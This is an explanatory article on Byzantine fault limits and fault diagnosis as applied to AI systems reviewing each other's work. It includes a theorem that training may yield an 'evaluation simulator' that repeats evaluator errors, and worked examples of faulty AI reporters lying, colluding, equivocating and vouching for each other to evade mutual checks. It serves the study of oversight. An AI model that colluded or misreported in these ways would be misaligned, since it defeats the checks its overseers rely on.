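# Byzantine fault limits and AI systems that check each other's reports

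## What does it mean for AI systems to check each other's reports?

Distributed computing is the study of how groups of machines work together by exchanging messages. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked what a group can still do when some members break down or send false information, and they have proved limits on how many faulty members it can tolerate. The proofs do not depend on what the members are made of, so the same limits may apply to AI systems that check one another's work when nobody knows which of them to trust.

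AI review of AI work is already common in software. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

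### A running example

Suppose a company wants to change the program that handles its customers' payments. It asks five AI systems, A to E, whether the change is safe. Each answers "safe" or "unsafe". Each then reads the other four answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and calls each of the other systems reliable or faulty. The change runs to many thousands of lines, and a flaw in it could be too subtle for the company's engineers to find, so no human can check the matter directly. The company has five answers and twenty judgments to go on. They might look like this:

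| Reporter | Answer | On A | On B | On C | On D | On E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | – | reliable | reliable | faulty | faulty |
| B | safe | reliable | – | reliable | faulty | faulty |
| C | safe | reliable | reliable | – | faulty | faulty |
| D | unsafe | faulty | faulty | faulty | – | reliable |
| E | unsafe | faulty | faulty | faulty | reliable | – |

The last five columns form the check record, which shows which systems each system called reliable or faulty. Researchers in fault diagnosis call this record a syndrome. Here the systems split into two groups, and each group calls its own members reliable and the other group's members faulty. Whether such a record is enough to identify the faulty systems depends on how many the company has to allow for.

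### Honest, reliable and faulty

A reporter is an AI system that gives an answer or a verdict on another system's answer, and n is the number of reporters, here five. An honest reporter follows the procedure and reports what it believes, but it can still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it gives the actual value of what was asked about, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. In the paper's example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and repeats a mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Similarly, reporter C could study the payments change carefully, miss a flaw and honestly answer "safe".

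A reliable reporter is honest and correct on the matter it is checking. A faulty reporter is dishonest, whether by malfunction or by intent, and f is the largest number of faulty reporters that a scheme allows for. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) uses a broader category that includes unreliable, corrupt, misbehaving and malicious AI components. When systems check each other's reports, it helps to distinguish honest error from dishonesty, because a reporter that merely missed a flaw has no reason to hide its mistake or to accuse the reporters that found the flaw.

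A Byzantine fault is a fault with no restriction on behaviour. A reporter with such a fault may lie, coordinate with others, tell different members different things, or behave correctly until the one occasion that matters. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold a problem from their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

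A Byzantine fault need not involve malice, despite the traitors in the story. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, observe that the earliest model of machines testing each other, from 1967, already had faults of this kind. Its inventors had no attacker in mind, but they let a broken unit produce any output, including those a clever liar would choose.

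### Four goals

People who propose that AI systems check each other may want any of four things: to make the systems agree, to get a true answer, to detect when a system is faulty, or to identify which one is faulty. A scheme can achieve one of these and fail at the rest.

Agreement means that all the honest reporters reach the same answer. Lamport and colleagues required that the loyal generals adopt a single plan and that a few traitors be unable to make them adopt a bad one, though they did not try to define a bad plan. With ordinary unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Even then, the agreed answer can be wrong. If a faulty radar sends meaningless readings to a missile defence system, a solution to the generals' problem ensures only that every working processor uses the same readings. Likewise, all five reporters could agree on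 "safe" when the payments change contains a serious flaw.

The usual way to get a true answer is to take a majority vote. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) describes the standard arrangement, in which n processors do the same job and the majority result hides the errors of up to t faulty ones, provided n is at least 2t + 1. As Lamport and colleagues point out, this assumes that all the non-faulty processors produce the same output. Copies of a payroll program running on the same data do, but AI systems judging the same code may reach different conclusions even when all of them are honest.

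A group tolerates faulty members when it reaches the right result despite them, and it can do so without learning who they are. Suppose the change is safe, A, B and C are reliable, and D and E are faulty. If D and E vote "unsafe", the group still reaches the right result, three to two. If E had voted "safe" to avoid attention, the result would still have been right, but the company would have had one less clue that E was faulty.

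Detecting a fault means knowing that one exists, sometimes without knowing which machine is faulty. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) give an example in *The Fault Detection Problem*. Two machines are each supposed to send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds the numbers and sends the total to a fourth. The fourth receives 23. Since the total should be at most 20, at least one of the other three machines is faulty, but the fourth cannot tell which, or how many. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov measure the precision of detection by the number of suspects, which ranges from one at best to everyone outside the group doing the checking at worst.

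Even detecting a fault is harder than it looks when the reporters are AI systems. If A answers "safe" and D answers "unsafe", one of them is wrong, since the change cannot be both. But the disagreement reveals a fault only if honest reporters never make mistakes. Otherwise, both reporters may be honest and one of them mistaken.

Identification means naming the faulty members correctly. It can fail by missing a faulty member or by accusing an honest one. Barborak and colleagues give a practical reason to want identification even where a majority vote would do. Once operators know which processors are sound, they can give each one a different job, whereas a vote needs all of them to repeat the same job. Identification is also useful with AI systems because a system that lied about the payments change is probably working on other code too, and its owner would want to withdraw it.

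Barborak and colleagues also mention that identification can produce a diagnosis that is already out of date. The 1967 model avoided this problem by assuming that faults are permanent. That assumption is reasonable for a burnt-out circuit but much weaker for an AI system, which might be honest about a hundred routine changes and lie about the next.

### Why there may be no trusted reporter

Mutual checking is difficult because the group has no trusted subset, meaning one or more reporters that the company knows in advance to be reliable. With even one such reporter, the company could accept its answer on the payments change, use its row of the check record to find the faulty members, and ignore everyone else.

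Developers could try to train an AI system to report what it knows by asking it many questions whose answers they know, rewarding correct answers, and hoping that the habit carries over to questions whose answers they don't know. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on why this might fail. The report used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its human questioners cannot observe. In one case that the report's readers discussed, a thief takes a diamond from a room and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond. A system trained on human judgments might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or it might learn to report whether a human looking at the picture would think so.

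Friedl and colleagues formalized this worry in a theorem, and one of their examples is close to the payments change. In it, an AI system learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. After training, the system is given code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. It could answer by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. Both ways of answering fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers on the new code.

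The proof makes this exact. Let Y be the truth about a piece of code, E the evaluator's best judgment of it, and D the system's answer. Consider two possible goals:

- Goal 1 gives a score of 1 when D is the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise.
- Goal 2 gives a score of 1 when D = E, and 0 otherwise.

During training the evaluator makes no mistakes, so the best prediction of E is always also the best prediction of Y, and the same answers get full marks under both goals. A system that pursues goal 2 in every situation therefore gets a perfect score in training. By assumption, the evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training, and there the system repeats them even though its own model of the world supports the correct answer. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. A training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour, and doesn't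 distinguish between systems with perfect training scores, may produce an evaluation simulator, so it can't guarantee an honest system.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then in almost all environments of the kind the paper studies, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. This is because copying the mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth.

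Because the theorem is about what can be achieved "with certainty", it gives no probability that training will go wrong, and it is compatible with honest systems emerging nearly every time. It also depends on training being "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues define by what the developers know. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others, and good evidence that a method favours honesty would take it outside the theorem. A method could also favour dishonesty. One commenter on ARC's announcement argued that predicting which observations will win human approval is easier than working out the true state of the world. The theorem covers only training that judges a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, among the things that future work should try.

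The theorem does not imply that any of the company's five reporters is faulty, and it does not give a value for f. It does rule out using a spotless record on checkable code to prove that a reporter will be honest about the payments change. An evaluation simulator could have such a record, because it passes every test whose answer the engineers can judge correctly. It needs no ill intent, but it is faulty in the sense used here because it does not report what it believes. Even proof of honesty would not be enough, because a trusted reporter must also be right.

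### The four premises of the majority limit

Without a trusted reporter, the company has to work from the check record. The majority limit is the result that mutual checks alone cannot guarantee identification unless reliable members outnumber faulty ones, so that n is at least 2f + 1. Barborak and colleagues credit it to Preparata, Metze and Chien, who published the 1967 model of mutual testing. Five reporters can satisfy the condition with two faulty members among them, but not with three. The limit rests on four premises:

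1. **Only the reports are visible.** The company sees what each reporter answered and what it said about the others. It cannot look inside a reporter, consult a tamper-proof log of who told what to whom, or test the change for itself.
2. **The faulty may coordinate.** They can vouch for each other, accuse the honest reporters and settle on a single false story. A guarantee has to hold against the best-planned lie, however unlikely that lie is in practice.
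3. **Reliable checkers are never wrong.** Every reporter that is not faulty judges every other reporter correctly. This premise works in the group's favour, and giving it up makes identification harder. It is also a strong one: Barborak and colleagues remark that real tests miss some faults even in a simple processor.
4. **The group must always give a verdict.** Every possible check record has to lead to a list of faulty members, including records that fit two opposite stories equally well. A company that could accept "cannot tell" as an answer would accuse fewer honest reporters, at the price of sometimes having no answer about the payments change on the day it needs one.

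## How many faulty members can a group have and still agree?

The majority limit applies when a company reads every reporter's statements in one check record, but members who need to agree may have no shared record. Suppose each of the five reporters controls one of the company's payment servers, and will either install the change there or block it. Payments will fail if some servers run the new program and others the old one, so the reporters have to make the same decision. They message each other directly, and a faulty reporter can tell one of the others "safe" and another "unsafe". Sending conflicting statements to different members is called equivocation, and it reduces the number of faulty members a group can tolerate. Five reporters satisfy the majority limit with two faulty members, but with ordinary messages they can be sure of agreeing only if at most one is faulty.

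### The three conditions

In Byzantine agreement, each member starts with an input, here its own view of the change, and ends with a decision. A procedure solves the problem if it guarantees three things however the faulty members behave:

- **Termination:** every honest member eventually decides.
- **Agreement:** no two honest members decide differently.
- **Validity:** the decision fits the honest members' inputs, in some sense that the designers fix beforehand.

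Roughgarden (2021) points out in *Foundations of Blockchains* that any two of termination, agreement and validity are easy to achieve. If every reporter always blocks the change, they terminate and agree without sending a message, but their decision doesn't depend on what they found in the code. If each reporter follows its own view, validity holds, but they may not agree.

The usual validity condition, strong unanimity, requires that if all the honest members have the same input, they decide on that input. Weak unanimity requires this only when no member is faulty.

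A closely related problem is broadcast, in which one member, the sender, must pass a value to everyone else. All honest members must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. This is the version with a commanding general and his lieutenants. A group that can solve broadcast can also reach agreement. Each reporter broadcasts its view, so every honest reporter ends up with the same list of five views, and they all apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority.

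### Why three members cannot tolerate one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that, with unsigned messages, a group with f faulty members can guarantee agreement if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 members in total. The result surprised people in the field, who by Lamport's account had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. All three worked at SRI, where a team building a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control had at first expected simple majority votes to be enough.

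The smallest case has three reporters, A, B and C, of which one may be faulty. A broadcasts its view, and B and C then tell each other what they heard from A. Here are three ways this could go:

| Case | Faulty | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said | B tells C that A said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | A | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | B | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

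The contradiction takes five steps:

1. In case 1, A is honest and sent "safe", so validity requires B to decide "safe".
2. In case 2, B receives exactly the same messages as in case 1. It therefore decides "safe" again.
3. In case 3, A is honest and sent "unsafe", so validity requires C to decide "unsafe".
4. In case 2, C receives exactly the same messages as in case 3. It therefore decides "unsafe" again.
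5. But B and C are both honest in case 2, and they have decided differently.

B can work out that somebody is lying. It cannot tell whether A sent two different messages or C is misreporting what A sent.

Lamport and colleagues give a version of this argument and then tell the reader to be "very suspicious" of it, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The argument is weak because the table covers only one exchange. B could ask C more questions, and a clever enough procedure might expose the liar. A proof has to rule out every procedure, however many rounds it takes. The 1980 paper has such a proof, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt found a shorter one in 1985, which Roughgarden presents as a thought experiment.

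Suppose we have a procedure that works for three members, A, B and C. We make two copies of each member's program and connect the six copies in a ring, in the order A, B, C′, A′, B′, C and back to A. Each copy is connected to one copy of each of the other two programs, just as in the original group. B, for example, is between A and C′. We give A the input "safe" and A′ the input "unsafe", and run all six copies honestly.

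Now take any two neighbours in the ring. They receive the same messages as they would in an ordinary group of three whose third member is faulty and is secretly running the other four copies. Since the procedure is supposed to withstand any faulty member, it must withstand that one, and three things follow:

- A and B could be the honest members of a group in which C is faulty. A sent "safe", so B decides "safe".
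- A′ and C′ could be the honest members of a group in which B is faulty. A′ sent "unsafe", so C′ decides "unsafe".
- B and C′ could be the honest members of a group in which A is faulty, so they must make the same decision.

The three cannot all hold, so the procedure does not exist. The argument also shows how a lying member can stay consistent through any number of rounds by running the honest members' programs on false inputs and passing on whatever they produce. A 2019 post about this proof on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts adds that the limit also holds for procedures that make random choices, even if they are allowed a small constant probability of error.

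### From three members to any number

Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by having three members simulate many. Suppose a procedure let six reporters agree despite two faulty ones. Three reporters could then each simulate two of the six. If one of the three were faulty, at most two of the simulated six would be faulty, which the procedure tolerates by assumption. The three would therefore agree despite one faulty member, which contradicts the result for three. The same argument works whenever n is at most 3f, since the members can then be divided into three groups of no more than f each.

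Requiring only approximate agreement does not let a group tolerate more faulty members. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal. This is because a procedure for agreeing on an approximate time could also settle a yes-or-no order, with one o'clock standing for "attack" and two o'clock for "retreat". AI systems that had to agree on a rough risk score would face the same limit, provided the scale was several times wider than the permitted gap between their scores.

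A group of four can still agree when one member is faulty. Suppose A sends a value to B, C and D, each of the three tells the other two what it received, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If A is honest and D is faulty, B gets the right value from both A and C, so the right value wins two to one even if D sends a false one. If A is faulty, it may send three different values, but B, C and D relay them honestly. All three then hold the same values and reach the same result, using a default such as "block" if there is no majority.

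To tolerate f faulty members, the procedure takes f + 1 rounds, because members have to report what others reported to them. The number of messages grows quickly. In the original version, the final round of a single broadcast takes 120 messages for seven members with two faulty, and 3,024 for ten members with three faulty.

### Overlapping quorums

Most practical systems use votes instead of relayed reports. A member accepts a result once it has q matching votes, where q is the quorum. A faulty member can vote both ways, which could let one honest member collect a quorum for "safe" while another collects one for "unsafe".

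Two quorums contain 2q votes between them but come from only n members, so at least 2q − n members must belong to both. An honest member votes only once. Two conflicting quorums are therefore impossible if their overlap is certain to contain an honest member, which means that

2q − n > f.

The quorum q can also be at most n − f, because faulty members may refuse to vote and the group must still be able to reach a decision. Substituting n − f for q gives 2(n − f) − n > f, or n > 3f, which is the same bound as before.

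| n | f | Smallest q with 2q − n > f | Votes that honest members can supply (n − f) | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | yes |

With four reporters and a quorum of q = 3, any two quorums share at least two members, at most one of which is faulty. Suppose D is faulty and A accepts "safe" on the votes of A, C and D. To accept "unsafe", B would need its own vote, a second vote from D, and a vote from A or C. A and C have already voted "safe" and won't vote again, so B can't accept "unsafe".

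With three reporters, one of them faulty, no value of q (the number of matching votes needed for a decision) works. Suppose q = 2, A votes "safe" and C votes "unsafe". A faulty B can vote "safe" to A and "unsafe" to C, so A and C each count two matching votes and reach opposite decisions. If q = 3, B can block every decision by staying silent.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a system on this rule, with 3f + 1 copies of a service and quorums of 2f + 1. A file service that ran on it was 3% slower than the standard version with no copies, so tolerating faults need not slow a service much. The quorum rule prevents conflicting decisions, but honest voters may be split so that no side reaches a quorum. In their system, one member therefore acts as leader and proposes what the others vote on, and the others replace it if it seems to have failed.

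Groups need extra members largely because faulty ones can equivocate, or tell different members different things. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains that when members can only crash, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f failures, with quorums of f + 1. Any two such quorums share at least one member, which is sufficient when nobody lies.

### What signatures change

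A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it. In the three-member case, C could no longer invent a message from A. If A sent "safe" to B and "unsafe" to C, B and C could compare the signed messages and see that A had contradicted itself. The ring argument also fails, because a faulty member cannot run a convincing copy of an honest one without its signing key. All this depends on the members knowing beforehand which key belongs to whom.

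With signatures, a group can agree on a sender's message no matter how many members are faulty. Both early papers contain procedures for this, and Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains a well-known one that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. The procedure has to handle messages that arrive at the last moment. Suppose A is meant to send its signed view in the first of two rounds, and the others forward it in the second. A faulty A could stay silent in the first round and send "safe" to B alone in the second. B would accept "safe", but C would have received nothing, and B would have no time left to tell C.

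Dolev and Strong's solution requires more signatures the later a message arrives. In round k, a member accepts a value only if it carries k different signatures, starting with the sender's. The member then adds its own signature and passes the value on. The procedure lasts f + 1 rounds, so a value that arrives in the last round must have f + 1 signatures. Since at most f members are faulty, at least one of those signatures belongs to an honest member, which has already sent the value to everybody. Honest members therefore finish with the same set of values. If the set contains exactly one value, they adopt it. Otherwise, they adopt the default.

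Signatures help less when the group must satisfy strong unanimity, which requires that if all honest members start with the same view, the group decides on that view. Suppose two of four reporters claim to have started with "safe" and the other two with "unsafe". One of these pairs is faulty, but it follows the procedure perfectly and lies only about its starting view. Strong unanimity requires the group to decide on whichever view the honest pair holds. The messages are identical whichever pair is honest, and every signature is genuine, so no procedure can get both cases right.

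Agreement therefore requires an honest majority. With signatures and reliable deadlines, an honest majority is also enough, since every member can broadcast its signed view and the group can take the majority. Abraham, Devadas and colleagues (2017), in *Brief Announcement*, note that tolerating fewer than n/2 faults among n members is the best possible for agreement but not for broadcast. This difference probably explains why *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) gives a procedure with signatures for any number of faults, while Lamport's later note on the paper gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed to tolerate f faults.

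### Deadlines

The procedures that relay messages in rounds, signed or unsigned, assume that members can tell when a message is missing, which means that they know how long a message can take. Castro and Liskov's voting system does not need to know this: delays can hold up its decisions but cannot make them conflict. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied how many faults a group can tolerate when its members are less sure about timing. In their middle case, which they called partial synchrony, either there is a time limit that nobody knows, or there is a known limit that starts to hold only at some unknown moment. The smallest group that can tolerate f faults then changes as follows:

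| Type of fault | Known time limit | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Members can only crash | any number of faults | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number for a sender's message, 2f + 1 for members' own inputs | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer reduce the number of members needed. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) proves this with three situations. In the first, A and B both start with "safe" and C has crashed, so A and B must eventually decide "safe" without hearing from C. In the second, B and C both start with "unsafe" and A has crashed, so B and C must decide "unsafe". In the third, A and C are honest, but messages between them are slow. B is faulty and sends a signed "safe" to A and a signed "unsafe" to C. A cannot distinguish this from the first situation, and C cannot distinguish it from the second,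 so A decides "safe" and C decides "unsafe" before they can compare B's two signatures.

If there is no time limit of any kind, a procedure without random choices cannot guarantee agreement when even one member might crash. Procedures that make random choices avoid this limit, but nobody can bound their running time in advance.

Dwork and colleagues reject the remedy of setting a deadline and treating late members as faulty, because too short a deadline could soon make every member count as faulty. Castro and Liskov add that an attacker could slow honest members down until the rest excluded them, which is usually easier than taking control of one. AI reporters may be especially exposed to both problems, since one that reads thousands of lines carefully could easily take longer than one whose report was fixed in advance.

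Deadlines also matter to anyone who reads the messages later. Under Dolev and Strong's rule, a signed message that would count if it arrived in one round is too late if it arrives in the next, but a member cannot prove afterwards when it received a message. The procedure therefore cannot convince an outsider who was offline at the time if half or more of the members are faulty. A company that read its reporters' messages the next morning would be such an outsider.

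### What agreement leaves open

Strong unanimity is a weak guarantee when there are many possible answers. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, give the example of sensors measuring a room's temperature. Honest readings differ slightly, so they are never unanimous, and the condition then allows the group to settle on a faulty sensor's number. If three honest reporters gave the payments change risk scores of 20, 22 and 25 and a faulty one gave it 90, the group could agree on 90 and still satisfy strong unanimity.

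Designers could set a stricter requirement that the decision be some honest member's input, but this is impossible when the possible answers greatly outnumber the members. They could instead let the group return a "no answer" value whenever it cannot settle on an honest input. For numbers, they could require a result within the range of the honest inputs, here 20 to 25. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that a range means nothing when the numbers are only labels, as with candidates in an election. The same would be true of a list of possible flaws in the code.

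None of these conditions stops a member from lying about its own input. If D believes the change is safe but tells all the others "unsafe", the broadcast still works, and every honest reporter records "unsafe" for D. The 1980 paper states that the procedure need not reveal which processors are faulty. To identify D as faulty, the others would have to check its report against the code, which is a separate task with its own limits.

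A majority vote also relies on honest members giving the same answer. Lamport and colleagues observe that ordinary processors will do so if they use the same input, but even a working clock can give two processors different readings if one reads it just before it advances and the other just after. Castro and Liskov also require every copy of their service to start in the same state and respond identically to the same request.

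The same input is not enough for AI reporters, because honest ones may still disagree about the code. Suppose reporters A, B and C are honest and D is faulty. A and B think the change is safe, but C has found a flaw. If D says "safe", the vote is three to one and the servers install the change. If D says "unsafe", the vote is tied and the default applies. D can therefore decide the outcome without equivocating or forging anything. Lamport and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a choice between two battle plans, but the payments change either has a flaw or does not, so one decision is wrong however evenly the honest reporters are divided.

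## When do mutual checks reveal which members are faulty?

To find out whether reporter D lied about the payments change, the company needs the reporters to check one another, and it needs a way to decide whose verdicts to believe.

### The 1967 model

The standard model of mutual checking began with computer chips. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, expected the next generation of computers to consist of single-chip units that nobody could take apart for diagnosis but that could test each other. A journal published the work in 1967. In the model, each test ends in a verdict of "reliable" or "faulty", and the value of the verdict depends on who gives it:

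| Reporter doing the checking | Reporter it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | "reliable" |
| reliable | faulty | "faulty" |
| faulty | either | anything |

Someone outside the group, here the company, collects the verdicts in a check record and tries to name the faulty members. The company knows that at most f members are faulty and that no member switches between reliable and faulty during the testing.

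Suppose the company suspects a particular set of reporters, F. If F is exactly the set of faulty members, everyone outside F is reliable, so whenever they checked someone, they must have called a member of F faulty and anyone else reliable. The members of F may have said anything. We say that F fits a record that meets this condition. The company can be certain who is faulty only if exactly one set of f or fewer reporters fits. A scheme guarantees identification if this holds for every record the reporters could produce.

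### Why half is too many

Suppose the company has four reporters, must allow for two faulty ones, and receives this record:

| Reporter | On A | On B | On C | On D | If C and D are faulty | If A and B are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | reliable | faulty | faulty | A tells the truth | A lies |
| B | reliable | – | faulty | faulty | B tells the truth | B lies |
| C | faulty | faulty | – | reliable | C lies | C tells the truth |
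| D | faulty | faulty | reliable | – | D lies | D tells the truth |

The record fits either A and B or C and D being the faulty pair, because in each case the other two would have judged everyone correctly.

The same can happen in any group with n = 2f. Divide the group into two halves, P and Q, with f members each, and let every member call its own half reliable and the other half faulty. This record is the same whether P or Q is the faulty half, so any rule that names the faulty members from it will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) extends the argument to groups with fewer than 2f members by including members who are faulty in both cases. With five reporters and three faulty, for example, A and B could vouch for each other, C and D could do the same, and E could be faulty either way. The faulty members can therefore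 be identified with certainty only if n is at least 2f + 1.

In the four-member record, each member is reliable under one explanation and faulty under the other, so the company cannot identify any member as definitely reliable or definitely faulty. The smallest set that is certain to contain all the faulty members is the whole group.

The faulty members have to coordinate to achieve this. If C had called D faulty, the faulty pair would have to be C and D. It could not be A and B, because a reliable C would have approved of a reliable D. Barborak and colleagues point out that the limit describes the worst case, and that a particular record can still reveal the faulty members when there are more of them than the limit allows.

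They also describe a variant of the model in which a faulty unit fails every test, even if its tester is faulty too. The argument for this assumption is that a long test is likely to turn up some mismatch. A single approval would then clear a member, and two reliable members who checked everyone could expose any number of faulty ones. The assumption is plausible for broken chips, which cannot arrange to pass each other's tests, but AI systems might vouch for each other on purpose.

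### Why a majority is enough

Now suppose that everyone checks everyone and that n is at least 2f + 1. The company can always identify the faulty members:

1. At least n − f reporters are reliable, which is more than half. Since they are never wrong, they all call each other reliable. The record therefore contains a set of more than n/2 reporters who all approve of each other.
2. Any such set has more than f members, so at least one of them is reliable.
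3. That member has called everyone else in the set reliable, and it is never wrong, so the whole set is reliable.
4. The company can take any member of the set and accept its verdicts on everyone outside it.

The company can identify faulty reporters by counting accusations, because a reporter is faulty exactly when more than f others accuse it. Any group of more than f accusers must include a reliable one. A faulty reporter always has more than f accusers, because every reliable reporter accuses it and there are at least f + 1 of them.

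In the five-member record from the start of the running example, D and E each have three accusers, while A, B and C each have two. If f = 2, D and E are faulty. They could try to hide by telling less obvious lies:

| Reporter | On A | On B | On C | On D | On E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | reliable | reliable | faulty | faulty |
| B | reliable | – | reliable | faulty | faulty |
| C | reliable | reliable | – | faulty | faulty |
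| D | reliable | faulty | faulty | – | faulty |
| E | faulty | reliable | faulty | reliable | – |
| **Accusers** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Here D accuses the other liar, E, and vouches for A, while E accuses A and vouches for B. This makes no difference, because two liars can give a reliable reporter at most two accusers, and they cannot remove the three accusers each liar already has.

All this depends on the value of f, which has to come from outside the record. If A, B and C were the faulty reporters in the original record, the company would still count three accusers each for D and E. It would then withdraw its only two reliable reporters, and it could not detect the mistake from the record.

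### How many checks a group needs

If every reporter checks every other, five reporters make 20 checks and a hundred make 9,900. Each check may mean reading a long report on thousands of lines of code, so it matters how many checks the company could skip.

Preparata and colleagues proved that each reporter must be checked by at least f others. Suppose f = 2 but only D checks E. If D is faulty, no reliable reporter has checked E, so the record can be the same whether or not E is faulty. If two reporters checked E and both were faulty, E would have to be reliable, because at most two reporters are faulty. A group of n reporters therefore needs at least n × f checks, which is ten when n = 5 and f = 2. When n = 2f + 1, the group can achieve this minimum by arranging the reporters in a circle and having each check the next f.

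Having f testers each is not always enough, though. Suppose up to two of five members may be faulty. A, B and C all check each other, D and E check each other, and A also checks D and E, so everyone has two testers. If A is faulty and D and E accuse each other, the company knows that one of those two is lying but has no reliable third party to ask. Barborak and colleagues give the full condition, which Hakimi and Amin proved in 1974. It requires that n ≥ 2f + 1, that each member has at least f testers, and that for every whole number p from 0 to f − 1, any set of n − 2f + p members has more than p testers outside the set. The example fails when p = 1, which applies to sets of two members, because D and E have only one outside tester.

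The company needs fewer checks if it only has to find one faulty member at a time. Suppose five reporters stand in a ring and each checks only the next, so A checks B, B checks C, and so on until E checks A. Duarte and colleagues describe diagnosis in this ring as impossible when two units are faulty, which is true only of identifying both. Say that E calls A faulty and every other verdict is "reliable". If E were faulty, D would also be faulty for calling E reliable, and so would C for calling D reliable. That would make three faulty reporters, one more than f, so E is reliable and A is faulty. B may be faulty too, since only A checked B, but the company can now ask E about B and trust the answer.

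### Choosing the checks one at a time

The company asked E about B only after seeing the earlier answers. Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, shows how much this kind of flexibility can save. He presents the problem as a puzzle about a room of knights, who always tell the truth, and a minority of spies, who say what they like. His method looks for one certain knight and then puts all further questions to that person. With five reporters, of which D and E are faulty, it might go like this:

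1. The company picks D as a candidate and asks A about it. A says "faulty". D now has more accusers than supporters, so the company sets A and D aside. Either D is faulty or A lied, so at least one of them is faulty, and at most one of the other three is.
2. The company picks B as the next candidate and asks C, who says "reliable". If B were faulty, C would be too, and that would make two faulty reporters among the three. B is therefore reliable.
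3. The company asks B about D and E, and B calls both faulty. Since f = 2, A and C must be reliable, and the company can stop after four questions.

In general, the company keeps asking about a candidate until its accusers outnumber its supporters, or until it has as many supporters as there are reporters who could still be faulty. With n reporters, at most f of them faulty, the method takes at most n + f − 1 questions, and Wildon proves that no method can guarantee fewer. For a hundred reporters with up to 49 faulty, that is 148 questions, compared with at least 4,900 if the company must choose all the checks in advance. The faulty reporters can force the maximum number of questions by always telling the truth.

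The majority limit still applies when the checks are chosen one at a time. Alon and colleagues discuss a puzzle about a factory with 100 machines that can test each other. If 50 are faulty and follow the two-halves strategy, no sequence of tests will find even one working machine.

### Random faults

So far the company has needed a limit on the number of faulty reporters. *Reliable Fault Diagnosis with Few Tests* (Pelc and Upfal, 1998) replaces this limit with a probability. Each member is independently faulty with probability p, which is less than one half. Faulty members may still say anything and coordinate their lies.

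No method can now be certain of success, since every member might be faulty. The two-halves argument also gives an exact minimum for the chance of error. For any set F, the record may be the same whether F is faulty or everyone outside F is. Smaller sets of faulty members are more likely, so the best policy is to accuse the smaller side, which fails when the faulty members are in the majority. For odd n, the probability of that is

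Q = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Some values are:

| Chance that a given reporter is faulty | Minimum error with 5 reporters | Minimum error with 15 reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

The error shrinks exponentially as the group grows, though slowly when p is close to one half.

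The company also needs fewer checks when faults are random. It can choose a panel just large enough to almost certainly have a reliable majority, have every panel member check everyone, and accept the panel's majority verdict. For a fixed chance of error, the panel can stay the same size as the group grows. If the company chooses checks one at a time, it can find one reliable panel member and have that member check everybody else. A large group then needs little more than one check per member.

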